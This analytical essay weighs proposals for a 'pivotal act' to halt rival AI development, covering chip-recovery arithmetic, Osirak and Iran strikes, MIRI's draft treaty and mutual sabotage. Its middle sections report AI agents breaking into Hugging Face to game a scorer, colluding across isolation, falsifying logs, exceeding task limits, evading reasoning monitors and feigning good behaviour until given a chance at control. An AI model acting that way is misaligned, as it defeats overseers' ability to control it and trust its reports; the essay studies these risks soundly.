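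All this assumes an AI with enormous abilities. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* considers a slower scenario, in which the first AGI cannot make tiny machines and would have to break into rival projects' computers and then watch the world for new projects. This could fail or lead to nuclear war. A government would be more willing to try it than a company, but would also be more likely to start a war by doing so. The post's author at first predicted that the first owners of AGI would probably hold back, but after discussion came to expect them to act, even at great risk, before AI that could improve itself had spread.

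A commenter there pointed out a tension between the claims that whoever attacks first wins and that nobody can stop new AI from appearing afterwards. The first implies that a pivotal act is feasible, and the second implies that attacking first doesn't win. The author accepted the logic but replied that a successful act could still be very bloody, so decent people would put it off while the worst actor would not. So anyone who thinks a tyrant could stop new AI after striking first should think a careful team could too, and vice versa.

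### How soon the chips would come back

A simple model shows how much an act would achieve if nobody enforced it. Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips, measured in computing power, doubles every T months. An act destroys a fraction f of a stock of size S, and the factories go on producing exactly as they would have done. After t months they have added S(2<sup>t/T</sup> − 1), because the stock would have grown by that amount anyway. The old level returns when this equals the amount destroyed, fS. Solving for t gives

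t = T × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + f).

If the act destroys every chip, f is 1 and the stock returns to its old level after exactly T months. This is because an industry whose cumulative output doubles every T months makes as many chips in the next T months as in its whole history.

The latest figure for T is nine months, from an entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dated 29 October 2026 and credited to Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You. It is based on the computing power of chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, rather than on the total stock. If sales kept growing at that rate, the stock would eventually grow at the same rate, but it has lately grown faster because sales rose about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies a doubling time of about 7.6 months. Using nine months therefore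 gives a more generous estimate of the time gained by disabling hardware.

| Share of chips destroyed | Months to return, doubling every 9 months | Months to return, doubling every 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 7.6 |

Even these figures overstate the delay, because a dangerous project doesn't need as many chips as the whole world had. If it needed only a tenth of them, destroying every chip would delay it by 9 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.1) months, or a little over five weeks. If the act missed a tenth of the chips and one project could collect them, there would be no delay. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the chips it makes with Google.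 At that rate, it would take Broadcom about ten weeks to ship as much computing power as Colossus 2 has.

Repeating the act would help less each time. If a team spared the factories and destroyed all the chips again whenever the stock returned to its old level, the stock would take 5.3 months to recover after the second act and 3.7 months after the third, because the factories would be producing faster by then. The team would need six such acts to keep the stock at or below its old level for two years, and about a hundred to do so for five. No sensible team would do this, so enforcement would have to include control over what the factories make for as long as the stopgap lasted.

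The model leaves out a lot. Shipped chips take time to install, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the largest designers and makes no explicit allowance for chips that wear out. Epoch thinks wear matters little, because the past two years' sales make up most of the stock. Recovery would take longer if the act also wrecked the buildings and their power supply, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Growth may also be slowing, though Epoch AI does not find the evidence statistically significant. Fear of another attack might deter investors, but it might also lead a government to pay for a crash programme.

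Better software, though, would shorten the recovery. If the number of chips needed to get the same result also halved every nine months, the world would regain its old effective computing power a little over six months after losing every chip.

Disabling the chip factories would cause a much longer delay. Nobody has ever had to rebuild all the world's advanced chip factories at once, so any estimate of the delay is a guess. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024, while its suppliers and its factories in Taiwan were intact. If the act also disabled every existing chip and production stopped everywhere for three years, the world would regain its old stock of chips 45 months after the act, assuming production resumed at its old level and growth rate.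 If the new factories instead opened at the size they would have reached without the act, it would take about 37 months.

Destroying the most advanced factories would cause a serious delay of three or four years, but it would affect far more than a few AI projects. Those factories also make processors for phones and ordinary computers, so billions of people would be deprived of new devices and spare parts. Supporters can argue that an act against chips is narrow or that an act against factories is lasting, but to achieve both they would need an enforcer who inspects every factory and lets only the harmless chips through.

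### Osirak, Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran

The closest historical cases are attempts by one state to destroy another's means of making nuclear weapons. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel's government claimed that the strike had stopped Iraq from building a nuclear bomb. Sceptics answer that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that Iraq would probably have lost its supply of nuclear fuel if it had tried to make any.

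Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the 1981 raid set off a secret weapons programme but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years after the raid Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. On this account, it makes little sense to ask how many years the raid gained, because Iraq had no weapons programme to delay when the raid took place.

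After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein committed himself to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the site, according to the Modern War Institute article *Operation Opera Redux*. The article draws on the political scientist Scott Silverstone's "preventive war paradox", in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run. Iraq did not get a bomb, but the 1991 Gulf War and the UN inspections that followed had more to do with that than the raid did.

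Stuxnet, a malicious computer program that damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, resembles a pivotal act more closely, since a small group prepared it in secret and it destroyed equipment without killing anyone. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. It remained secret until June 2010, when a security company in Belarus found it on a customer's computer. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration internally estimated that the wider campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Some experts inside and outside the government doubted this, because enrichment soon recovered. The analyst Ivanka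 Barzashka argued in 2013 that Iran's capacity had grown despite the attack, and that Iran had learned to protect its plants better, which would make a second attack harder.

In June 2025 the attackers used far more force. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June, and American bombers struck the three main nuclear sites on 22 June. President Trump announced that the strikes had obliterated them. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, but the director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In early July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

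Part of the disagreement was about what had survived. Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and by November inspectors still had not been able to check where the uranium was. A team that had disabled the world's GPUs would have a similar problem with hidden chips, so it would not know the value of f in the model.

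In *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, Chellaney (2025) warned that the strikes might make an Iranian bomb inevitable, but he wrote while they were still under way, before anyone could assess the damage. He also counts Israel's 2007 raid on a reactor in Syria as only a delay, which seems unfair because Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. That raid is the best precedent that supporters of a single strike could cite.

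*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, suggests why strikes on Syria and Iran might have different results. A well-aimed strike may halt a nuclear programme for a while, but a state with advanced capabilities may respond by intensifying its efforts. Attacks can also drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. The AI industry is highly advanced, with tens of thousands of skilled people and more than one government eager to support it, so Syria is probably the wrong precedent.

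Extending these cases to AI is an inference, and some of the differences favour those who defend pivotal acts. None of the attackers had a machine that could search the whole Earth, and a data centre that draws as much power as a city is harder to hide than an enrichment plant, which can be built under a mountain. But Braut-Hegghammer's mechanism would probably apply to AI too. The raid gave Iraq a reason to seek a bomb, which it had not acted on before. After a pivotal act, every government would know that a private group could disarm it at will, and many would want their own AI as protection.

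The attackers in these cases were also states, which could survive the anger they caused. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, lists international sanctions and all-out war among the risks to the attacker. It also warns that a strike forgoes milder solutions that might have emerged with time, such as regime change or the international pressure that ended Libya's programme. A team of engineers would face the same risks without a state's army or territory.

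### What the time would be for

Supporters hope to do far more than a few months, or even four years, would allow. The defender who suggested the Moon base expected the full alignment problem to take centuries of thinking, though fast computer emulations of researchers might shorten that. He or she was also happy for humanity to spend twenty years, or a hundred, arguing about whether the act had been proper. Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance human intelligence first, which would also take longer than the delay from a single strike on hardware. These plans would need decades of enforcement.

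Such halts also need a way to end. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* sets out the hope that the first people to control AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits so that other governments accept it, and enforce it with as little force as possible. They would then use their obedient AI to work out how to build one with good values of its own, and hand control to that AI before somebody ruthless took over. A commenter objected that the handover could not be undone if the values turned out to be wrong, and that people disagree about which values are right. The commenter preferred an AI that takes instructions, perhaps from a UN commission. The halt would therefore end with a permanent decision that people deeply disagree about, and whoever was enforcing the halt would have the most influence over the decision's timing.

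A team that removed every rival might still have to hurry. In another discussion, one participant invented a case in which a man named Dave launches an AI with the UN Security Council's approval. The AI permanently shuts down every competing project and lets a worldwide electorate choose the values of its successor. But the choice has to be made quickly, for reasons unrelated to competitors, and nobody notices a flaw in one of the candidates. If that candidate wins, people live long and happy lives while the new AI gently persuades them to have fewer descendants, and humanity dies out over a few dozen generations. The story is contrived, but it shows that ending the race and having time to think are separate things, though supporters tend to treat them as one.

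An essay in Palladium, an American magazine about politics and technology, gives reasons to doubt that a "singleton", Bostrom's word for one agent that controls the whole world, could keep its purpose for so long. It argues that minds and governments hold together only while they struggle against something outside themselves. Without an outside enemy, a power splits into factions, because its departments want different things even when they agree on ultimate values, and the fighting destroys every commitment that does not help somebody win. Its values also stop making sense as it changes the world they were made for. The essay adds that results in logic, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, rule out a reasoning system that can fully model its own consequences, and that MIRI's search for a provably stable agent failed.

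The logical part of this argument is weaker than the political part. A system that cannot prove everything about itself may still behave steadily for a very long time, and MIRI's failure to find a proof of stability does not show that stability is impossible. The political claim also has counterexamples, at least over the few decades a stopgap would need to last. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns kept most Europeans out of the country for over two hundred years with almost no foreign threat, and the policy ended more because of foreign warships than because of boredom.

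If the essay is right, a pivotal act would not lead to a permanent tyranny, because the tyrants would quarrel, but their quarrel would also end the enforcement of the halt. The team would have a common enemy until it won. Afterwards, its members would have to agree on when to end the halt and who should choose what came next. If they could not agree, the race would start again among people who already had the AI.

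## Whether a small team could trust its AI with the task

A team could disagree about when to end the halt only if its AI had carried out the act as instructed. Critics often call pivotal acts overconfident without specifying whether the team would be too sure that its AI is aligned, that the act will work as planned, or of its own ability to foresee the consequences.

Any one of these beliefs can be wrong while the others are right. An aligned AI might miss one rival's hardware, and an act that went exactly to plan might start a war. If a team is 90 per cent confident in each belief and treats them as independent, it should be only about 73 per cent confident that all three are true. Some errors would do far more harm than others. An act that failed might leave the world roughly where it was, but an AI that turned on its makers might leave nobody able to try again.

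Scott's planners were mostly wrong about consequences. In Tanzania, Nyerere's government moved the farmers as planned but misjudged the effect on harvests. A team with a powerful AI would first have to ask whether the AI had aims of its own, which Nyerere never had to ask about the lorries.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of pivotal acts, does not claim that anyone has an AI fit to carry one out. He argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI operates at a level where a misaligned one would kill everybody. They can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but after that point nobody would survive a serious enough mistake to learn from it. He expects that people would solve alignment, as they do other hard scientific problems, if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks they could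 perhaps build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future.

He argues that practising on safe systems would not be enough. Engineers have to train the AI while it is too weak to hurt them and use it once it is strong enough to do so, and its good behaviour has to survive the change. A more capable AI has more options, both in the world and in its own reasoning, so it may develop faults that the weaker version never had or return to one that the engineers thought they had fixed. For instance, an AI might learn to behave well in order to deceive its programmers. If this fault appears about as early as the average fault, roughly half of a superintelligence's faults will first appear after the AI has begun hiding things.

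Yudkowsky acknowledges that the figure of one half is a guess made in ignorance. It would be smaller if deception tended to appear late. Engineers could also try to provoke the later faults early, while they are harmless, but they would have to predict the faults correctly, produce them in a realistic form, and find remedies that still worked on the stronger system. Yudkowsky doubts that they would manage all of this. They also could not practise the act itself, because other people would notice before they had made a thousand failed attempts to burn all the GPUs.

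Critics who say Yudkowsky trusts AI too much have therefore misread him. He also doubted that any team could get into a position to act, and MIRI did not claim to foresee the long-run future.

Before acting, a team would have to judge that its AI was reliable enough, that it would reach every dangerous project, and that the team could cope with what followed. Because of the unilateralist's curse, the team that acted would probably be one of the more confident ones.

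Defenders can answer that if a team thought extinction was otherwise nearly certain, it might gamble on an AI it trusted only 60 per cent. But the team would have no more chance to test its belief about the danger of waiting than to test the AI.

### Rehearsal and feedback

The planners Scott describes ignored feedback that came while they could still change course. A team that carried out one worldwide act would learn whether its assumptions were right only when it was too late to correct them.

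A rehearsal could make up for some of this. The team might build a copy of a data centre and tell its AI to disable it, or run the whole plan in a simulation. But the copy would not include rivals who fight back, and a trial on a rival's real hardware would reveal the plan.

Even a test of an AI can go wrong. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, investigated four incidents in which Claude had been told it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched a very large collection of transcripts, using Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. This is somewhat reassuring about how often such incidents happen, although the company was relying on its own AI to look for its AI's misconduct.

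The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar failure in a routine test of hacking ability. AISI later explained that it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. During the test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A team practising an attack on the world's AI hardware would run the same risk in a more dangerous exercise.

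Some faults appear only in real use. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how Anthropic gave one of its models a new 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely inside the company. According to Anthropic's documentation, the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while staff were monitoring the model at work. The institute concludes that developers should rely mainly on releasing a model in stages, monitoring it in use and repeatedly deciding whether to let it continue.

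This is close to Scott's advice to take small steps, although the institute was not writing about him. A milder pivotal act could follow some of that advice. Bensinger's emulated researchers, for example, would intervene in one project at a time, so their makers could watch the early interventions and stop if something went wrong. A surprise attack on all rivals could not be done in stages, because the first stage would warn the others.

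### How AI agents behaved in 2026

In the most thoroughly investigated incident, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the work.

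OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unintentionally set many of them impossible tasks, and they broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Many were also interested in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsifications, all of them small.

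A pivotal act would probably need many copies of an AI working at once, and a small team could not watch them all. The team would have to rely on barriers between the copies and on records of what each one did. At OpenAI, such barriers failed and some of the records were false.

The incident is also less alarming in some ways. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not take over the world, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. The investigators looked at only part of the affair, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. But the incident was not unique. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

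AISI found something similar under more controlled conditions. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute gave it a security task in a simulation, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the limits of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits more clearly, Astra still occasionally went beyond them.

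One argument for building a Task AGI is that it can ask its users about an unclear order. Astra often asked for permission before attacking. In reply, it received an automated instruction to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking therefore makes an AI safer only if somebody gives it a proper answer and it respects that answer. A few people directing thousands of simultaneous operations would not have time to answer every question.

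Results without safeguards are the more relevant ones for a pivotal act, although people usually discount them and are right to do so for ordinary products. OpenAI's safeguards are meant to stop its models from attacking other people's computers, so a team that wanted its AI to break into every rival's systems would have to remove them. The team would then depend on the AI's own respect for limits, which is what AISI was measuring.

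OpenAI reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same model. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from inside the company, OpenAI also found that Astra set off about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

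OpenAI's test showed Astra to be far safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI's showed it to be far more dangerous. Both results could be right, because the tests offered different temptations, and OpenAI had designed its test around an incident it already knew about. A model can learn to resist one kind of temptation without learning to stay within its limits in general. A team relying on OpenAI's test alone would have been badly misled about Astra's behavior in AISI's simulation, and a pivotal act would differ from either test much more than the tests differed from each other.

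The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse in some respects. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, wrote that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI found the problem through testing and kept the model from the public. But the case also shows that a newer model can be less trustworthy than its predecessor, so a team could not assume that more capable versions of its AI would be better aligned.

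Anthropic has reported more encouraging results. It rated the misalignment risk of its model Claude Opus 5.5 as "low", and in a study it published in August, AI researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. These results count against the view that nobody can make any progress on alignment with present methods. They are less reassuring for a team planning a pivotal act, because a risk low enough for an ordinary product might be far too high for an act that affects everyone. Researchers can also mitigate only the failures they have found, and after testing Astra, AISI called the detection of new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

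OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, after resuming training with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, rates it about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes findings from the system card that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading and the demands on the models to rise. The scores alone don't establish that, but a team would have good reason to worry about an AI that was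 getting better at spotting tests.

### How far "Critical" is from every GPU in the world

The same models have become much better at the kind of work a pivotal act might require. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own set of rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a "Critical" level for hacking. According to OpenAI, a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

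- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, when told only the general goal.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to reach the Critical level. Outside tests suggest that many systems are still beyond its reach. The security company Irregular gave the model challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top category.

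AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, but announced at the start of December that two had. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

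The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones in several ways. It had no human defenders watching for intruders, some standard protections were off, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that the results also did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh thought many real companies might be less secure than the simulated one, and AISI believes the models can do more than its test showed.

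Disabling AI hardware worldwide would be a much larger job than breaking into one network. The AI would have to get into almost every place with enough chips to build a dangerous system, at nearly the same time, before the owners could disconnect their machines, and then cause damage they could not repair by wiping the machines and starting again. Neither of OpenAI's conditions for a Critical rating requires a model to do any of this. A model with that rating would be considerably closer to the act Critch described, in which an AI breaks into a few competitors' computers and destroys their data, than to burning all GPUs.

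A run of successes against one network is also weak evidence that a model would succeed against many. A model with a true success rate of only 78 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12, so a perfect score on 12 attempts cannot rule out that rate with much confidence. At 78 per cent, it would have about an 8 per cent chance of breaking into ten similar networks without a failure. Even at 99 per cent, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of breaking into fifty without a failure. An attacker can often try again, but a failed attempt may alert the other targets. The targets may also have similar AI helping them, since OpenAI plans to give defenders wider access to Astra's hacking abilities.

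The gap could close quickly, though. In April 2026, AISI was testing models on a small, weakly defended network, and by December models had just beaten the hardest one it had. AISI knew its test better than anyone and still misjudged how long it would last. A team would find it much harder to foresee how every government and company would respond to an unprecedented attack.

### What a clean test record would be worth

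If a team's AI exceeds its limits in a simulation, or lies about what it has done, the team knows enough to stop. A clean record is much weaker evidence that the AI can be trusted, partly because tests can miss rare failures. An AI that betrays its operators in one task out of a hundred will still get through 300 tests without a failure about 5 per cent of the time. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, a team would need about 3,000 clean tests. These calculations would apply to the act itself only if it were just like the tests.

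A pivotal act would differ from the team's tests in the way that matters most, because it would give the AI a real chance to take control. An AI that wanted such a chance would have good reason to behave well until it came. Suppose a team thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its AI is like this. If such an AI would pass every test, and a trustworthy AI would too, then a perfect score leaves the chance at one in five, however many tests the team runs.

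Whether an AI recognises tests therefore matters more for a pivotal act than for most other uses. AISI named such recognition as the main limitation of its results on Astra, which may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. A model that recognises a test might attack more freely because it thinks nothing is real, or behave better because it thinks somebody is watching. Reading the AI's reasoning might help a team tell which has happened, but OpenAI has written that developers also need other ways to check alignment.

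The events of 2026 give some support to the view that alignment can be learned in steps. Agents cheated, falsified records and exceeded their instructions while they were too weak to do irreparable harm, so researchers could study faults that Yudkowsky feared might stay hidden until too late. But he never claimed that all such faults would stay hidden, and nobody knows which ones have yet to appear.

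A team could gather better evidence by giving its AI many smaller real tasks over several years, watching it closely, and correcting what went wrong. It could do this only if its rivals were years behind. A team that expected a careless competitor to catch up within months would have to decide using whatever evidence it had.

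## Whether the alternatives are less imposed

Critics of pivotal acts would rather no team ever had to decide whether to carry one out. Most of them still want protection from rogue AI, though, and a safeguard that works everywhere has to deal with people who don't want it. The alternatives therefore raise the same questions as a pivotal act: who decides, who can refuse, who monitors, and whether anyone can undo the result.

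### Critch's pivotal process

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch divides the decisive change among many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, far more secure, and keep a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters ready to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several companies and states designed, built and installed different parts of it.

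He thinks a process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it avoids the fear and the hiring problems that come with a plan to act alone. He does not predict that it will succeed, and he asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that the immune system would be enough.

Yudkowsky replied by asking how the world dictatorship running the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether its drones would kill political leaders who objected, and who would control the drones. He thought nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening than burning GPUs until Critch made it less vague.

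Another participant in the discussion, who knew a good deal about computer security, thought a non-nuclear pulse weapon would still need a conventional warhead, so the network would consist of missiles, and a false alarm would launch one. If the missiles were in the United States and the suspect computer was in China or Russia, the system might fire into another country. Someone else argued that computers would have to do most of the monitoring, and that a rogue AI could probably hack any system complex enough to recognise it. The AI could then keep the alarm silent while it shielded itself, or send back false reports that the emitters had fired.

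Yudkowsky's questions assume a single ruler, whereas Critch describes separate jurisdictions. A government that owned the emitters on its own soil could switch them off, so the network would not need a dictator. But a country that refused to install any would be a safe place to run a dangerous AI, and the others would have to either tolerate the gap or close it by force. Critch doesn't say which. The more freely each party can refuse, the less the process resembles a pivotal act and the less certain it is to work.

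### Gain-of-function research as a precedent

Critch hoped that frightening demonstrations would win support for regulation, but Wentworth doubted it. He argued that gain-of-function research had already provided plenty of them, and that there were many ideas for regulating it, yet it had not been banned. He thought this research was an easier case than AI, because everybody knows what a plague is and no large industry profits from the experiments.

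The history partly supports him. In 2011, news spread that two research groups had made bird flu able to pass through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause and later extended it to about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS. It resumed funding in December 2017, with proposals reviewed case by case. Florida banned research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens in 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended funding for it in the US until officials had written a new policy.

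Wentworth's example is therefore only slightly weaker than it was in 2022. Demonstrated danger did eventually lead one government to act, but the order controls only federal money and does not forbid privately funded experiments, and a later president could revoke it. It also came more than five years after the start of a pandemic that many Americans blame on a laboratory, though scientists still dispute its origin. AI is easier to regulate in one respect, because a dangerous virus needs only a small laboratory, while the most advanced AI still needs thousands of specialised chips.

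### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed answer to Yudkowsky's questions comes from his own institute, which by 2025 was campaigning for an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a draft text that governments could sign and explains the reasons for each article.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations need approval and monitoring. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems, and hardly anyone outside the industry owns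 enough chips for the limit to apply to them.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to reach the banned level. But better algorithms would undo this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable AI in about six days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. It requires each country to keep track of people working in neighbouring fields, and it suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and placing American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. This is feasible because the leading companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, but it would be a large intrusion on those people.

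An executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, makes the important decisions under the agreement. Both must agree before it acts, and either can veto a decision by the agreement's technical staff. The council can add members, and it can amend the agreement without a vote by the other countries, which may only send it recommendations. About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the two countries and would have no vote through their governments unless the council expanded.

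Surprise inspections also need the council's consent. Because the United States and China must both agree, either could block an inspection of its own sites, which no other country could do. To compensate, the draft lets both use their intelligence services to run their own verification, with full access to the information the technical staff collect.

A country may decline to join, but it then loses access to AI chips. If there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, any member may take "Protective Actions", which the draft says include hacking, seizing chips and, with force as a last resort, military strikes. The member must explain its action publicly as soon as security permits, and stop once the threat is gone. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and since its decisions need consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding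 against itself. The unilateralist's curse also applies here, because the member most convinced by the evidence can strike first.

Leaving the treaty is no easier than staying out of it. A country must give twelve months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and accept that it may still be attacked if it tries to build superintelligence. These terms go beyond those of the earlier treaties the drafters examined. The drafters cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

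But the agreement as a whole would be much easier to reverse than the destruction of the world's GPUs, because the chips would survive. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the chips and the factories, which might force a country that broke the agreement to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They chose the milder version partly because governments are more likely to accept it. Their proposal would lift the restrictions after alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years, among other conditions. Both council members would have to agree to lift them, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely.

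The drafters accept that governments could abuse the monitoring, but argue that the present course is more likely to end in authoritarian rule. They say that perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence built by a private company. The same could fairly be said of a team carrying out a pivotal act. The comparison favours the agreement if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, people would accept surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never have come.

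### Mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain AI development without a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja defended it against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a superpower would not stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage that nobody could overcome, and would probably threaten to sabotage the project first. If each side knows this, neither has much reason to seek such an advantage.

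Sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. To keep the threats from escalating, the proposal asks governments to make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

A threat of sabotage requires far less agreement than a treaty, but it also obtains less consent. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes states limiting their own AI development and coercing rivals into doing the same by threatening to sabotage them. A state that wrecks a rival's data centre does what Critch's imagined institution would do to a competitor. The main difference is that the rival can retaliate, which gives both sides a reason for restraint. Countries too weak to sabotage anybody lack that protection and would have to accept whatever the superpowers tolerated.

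Deterrence also depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than the proposal's supporters admit. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't detect a new algorithm. And a government that can't tell an ordinary project from a dangerous one may attack the wrong one. If, for illustration, each of two superpowers had a 2 per cent chance a year of making that mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack over ten years would be about a third.

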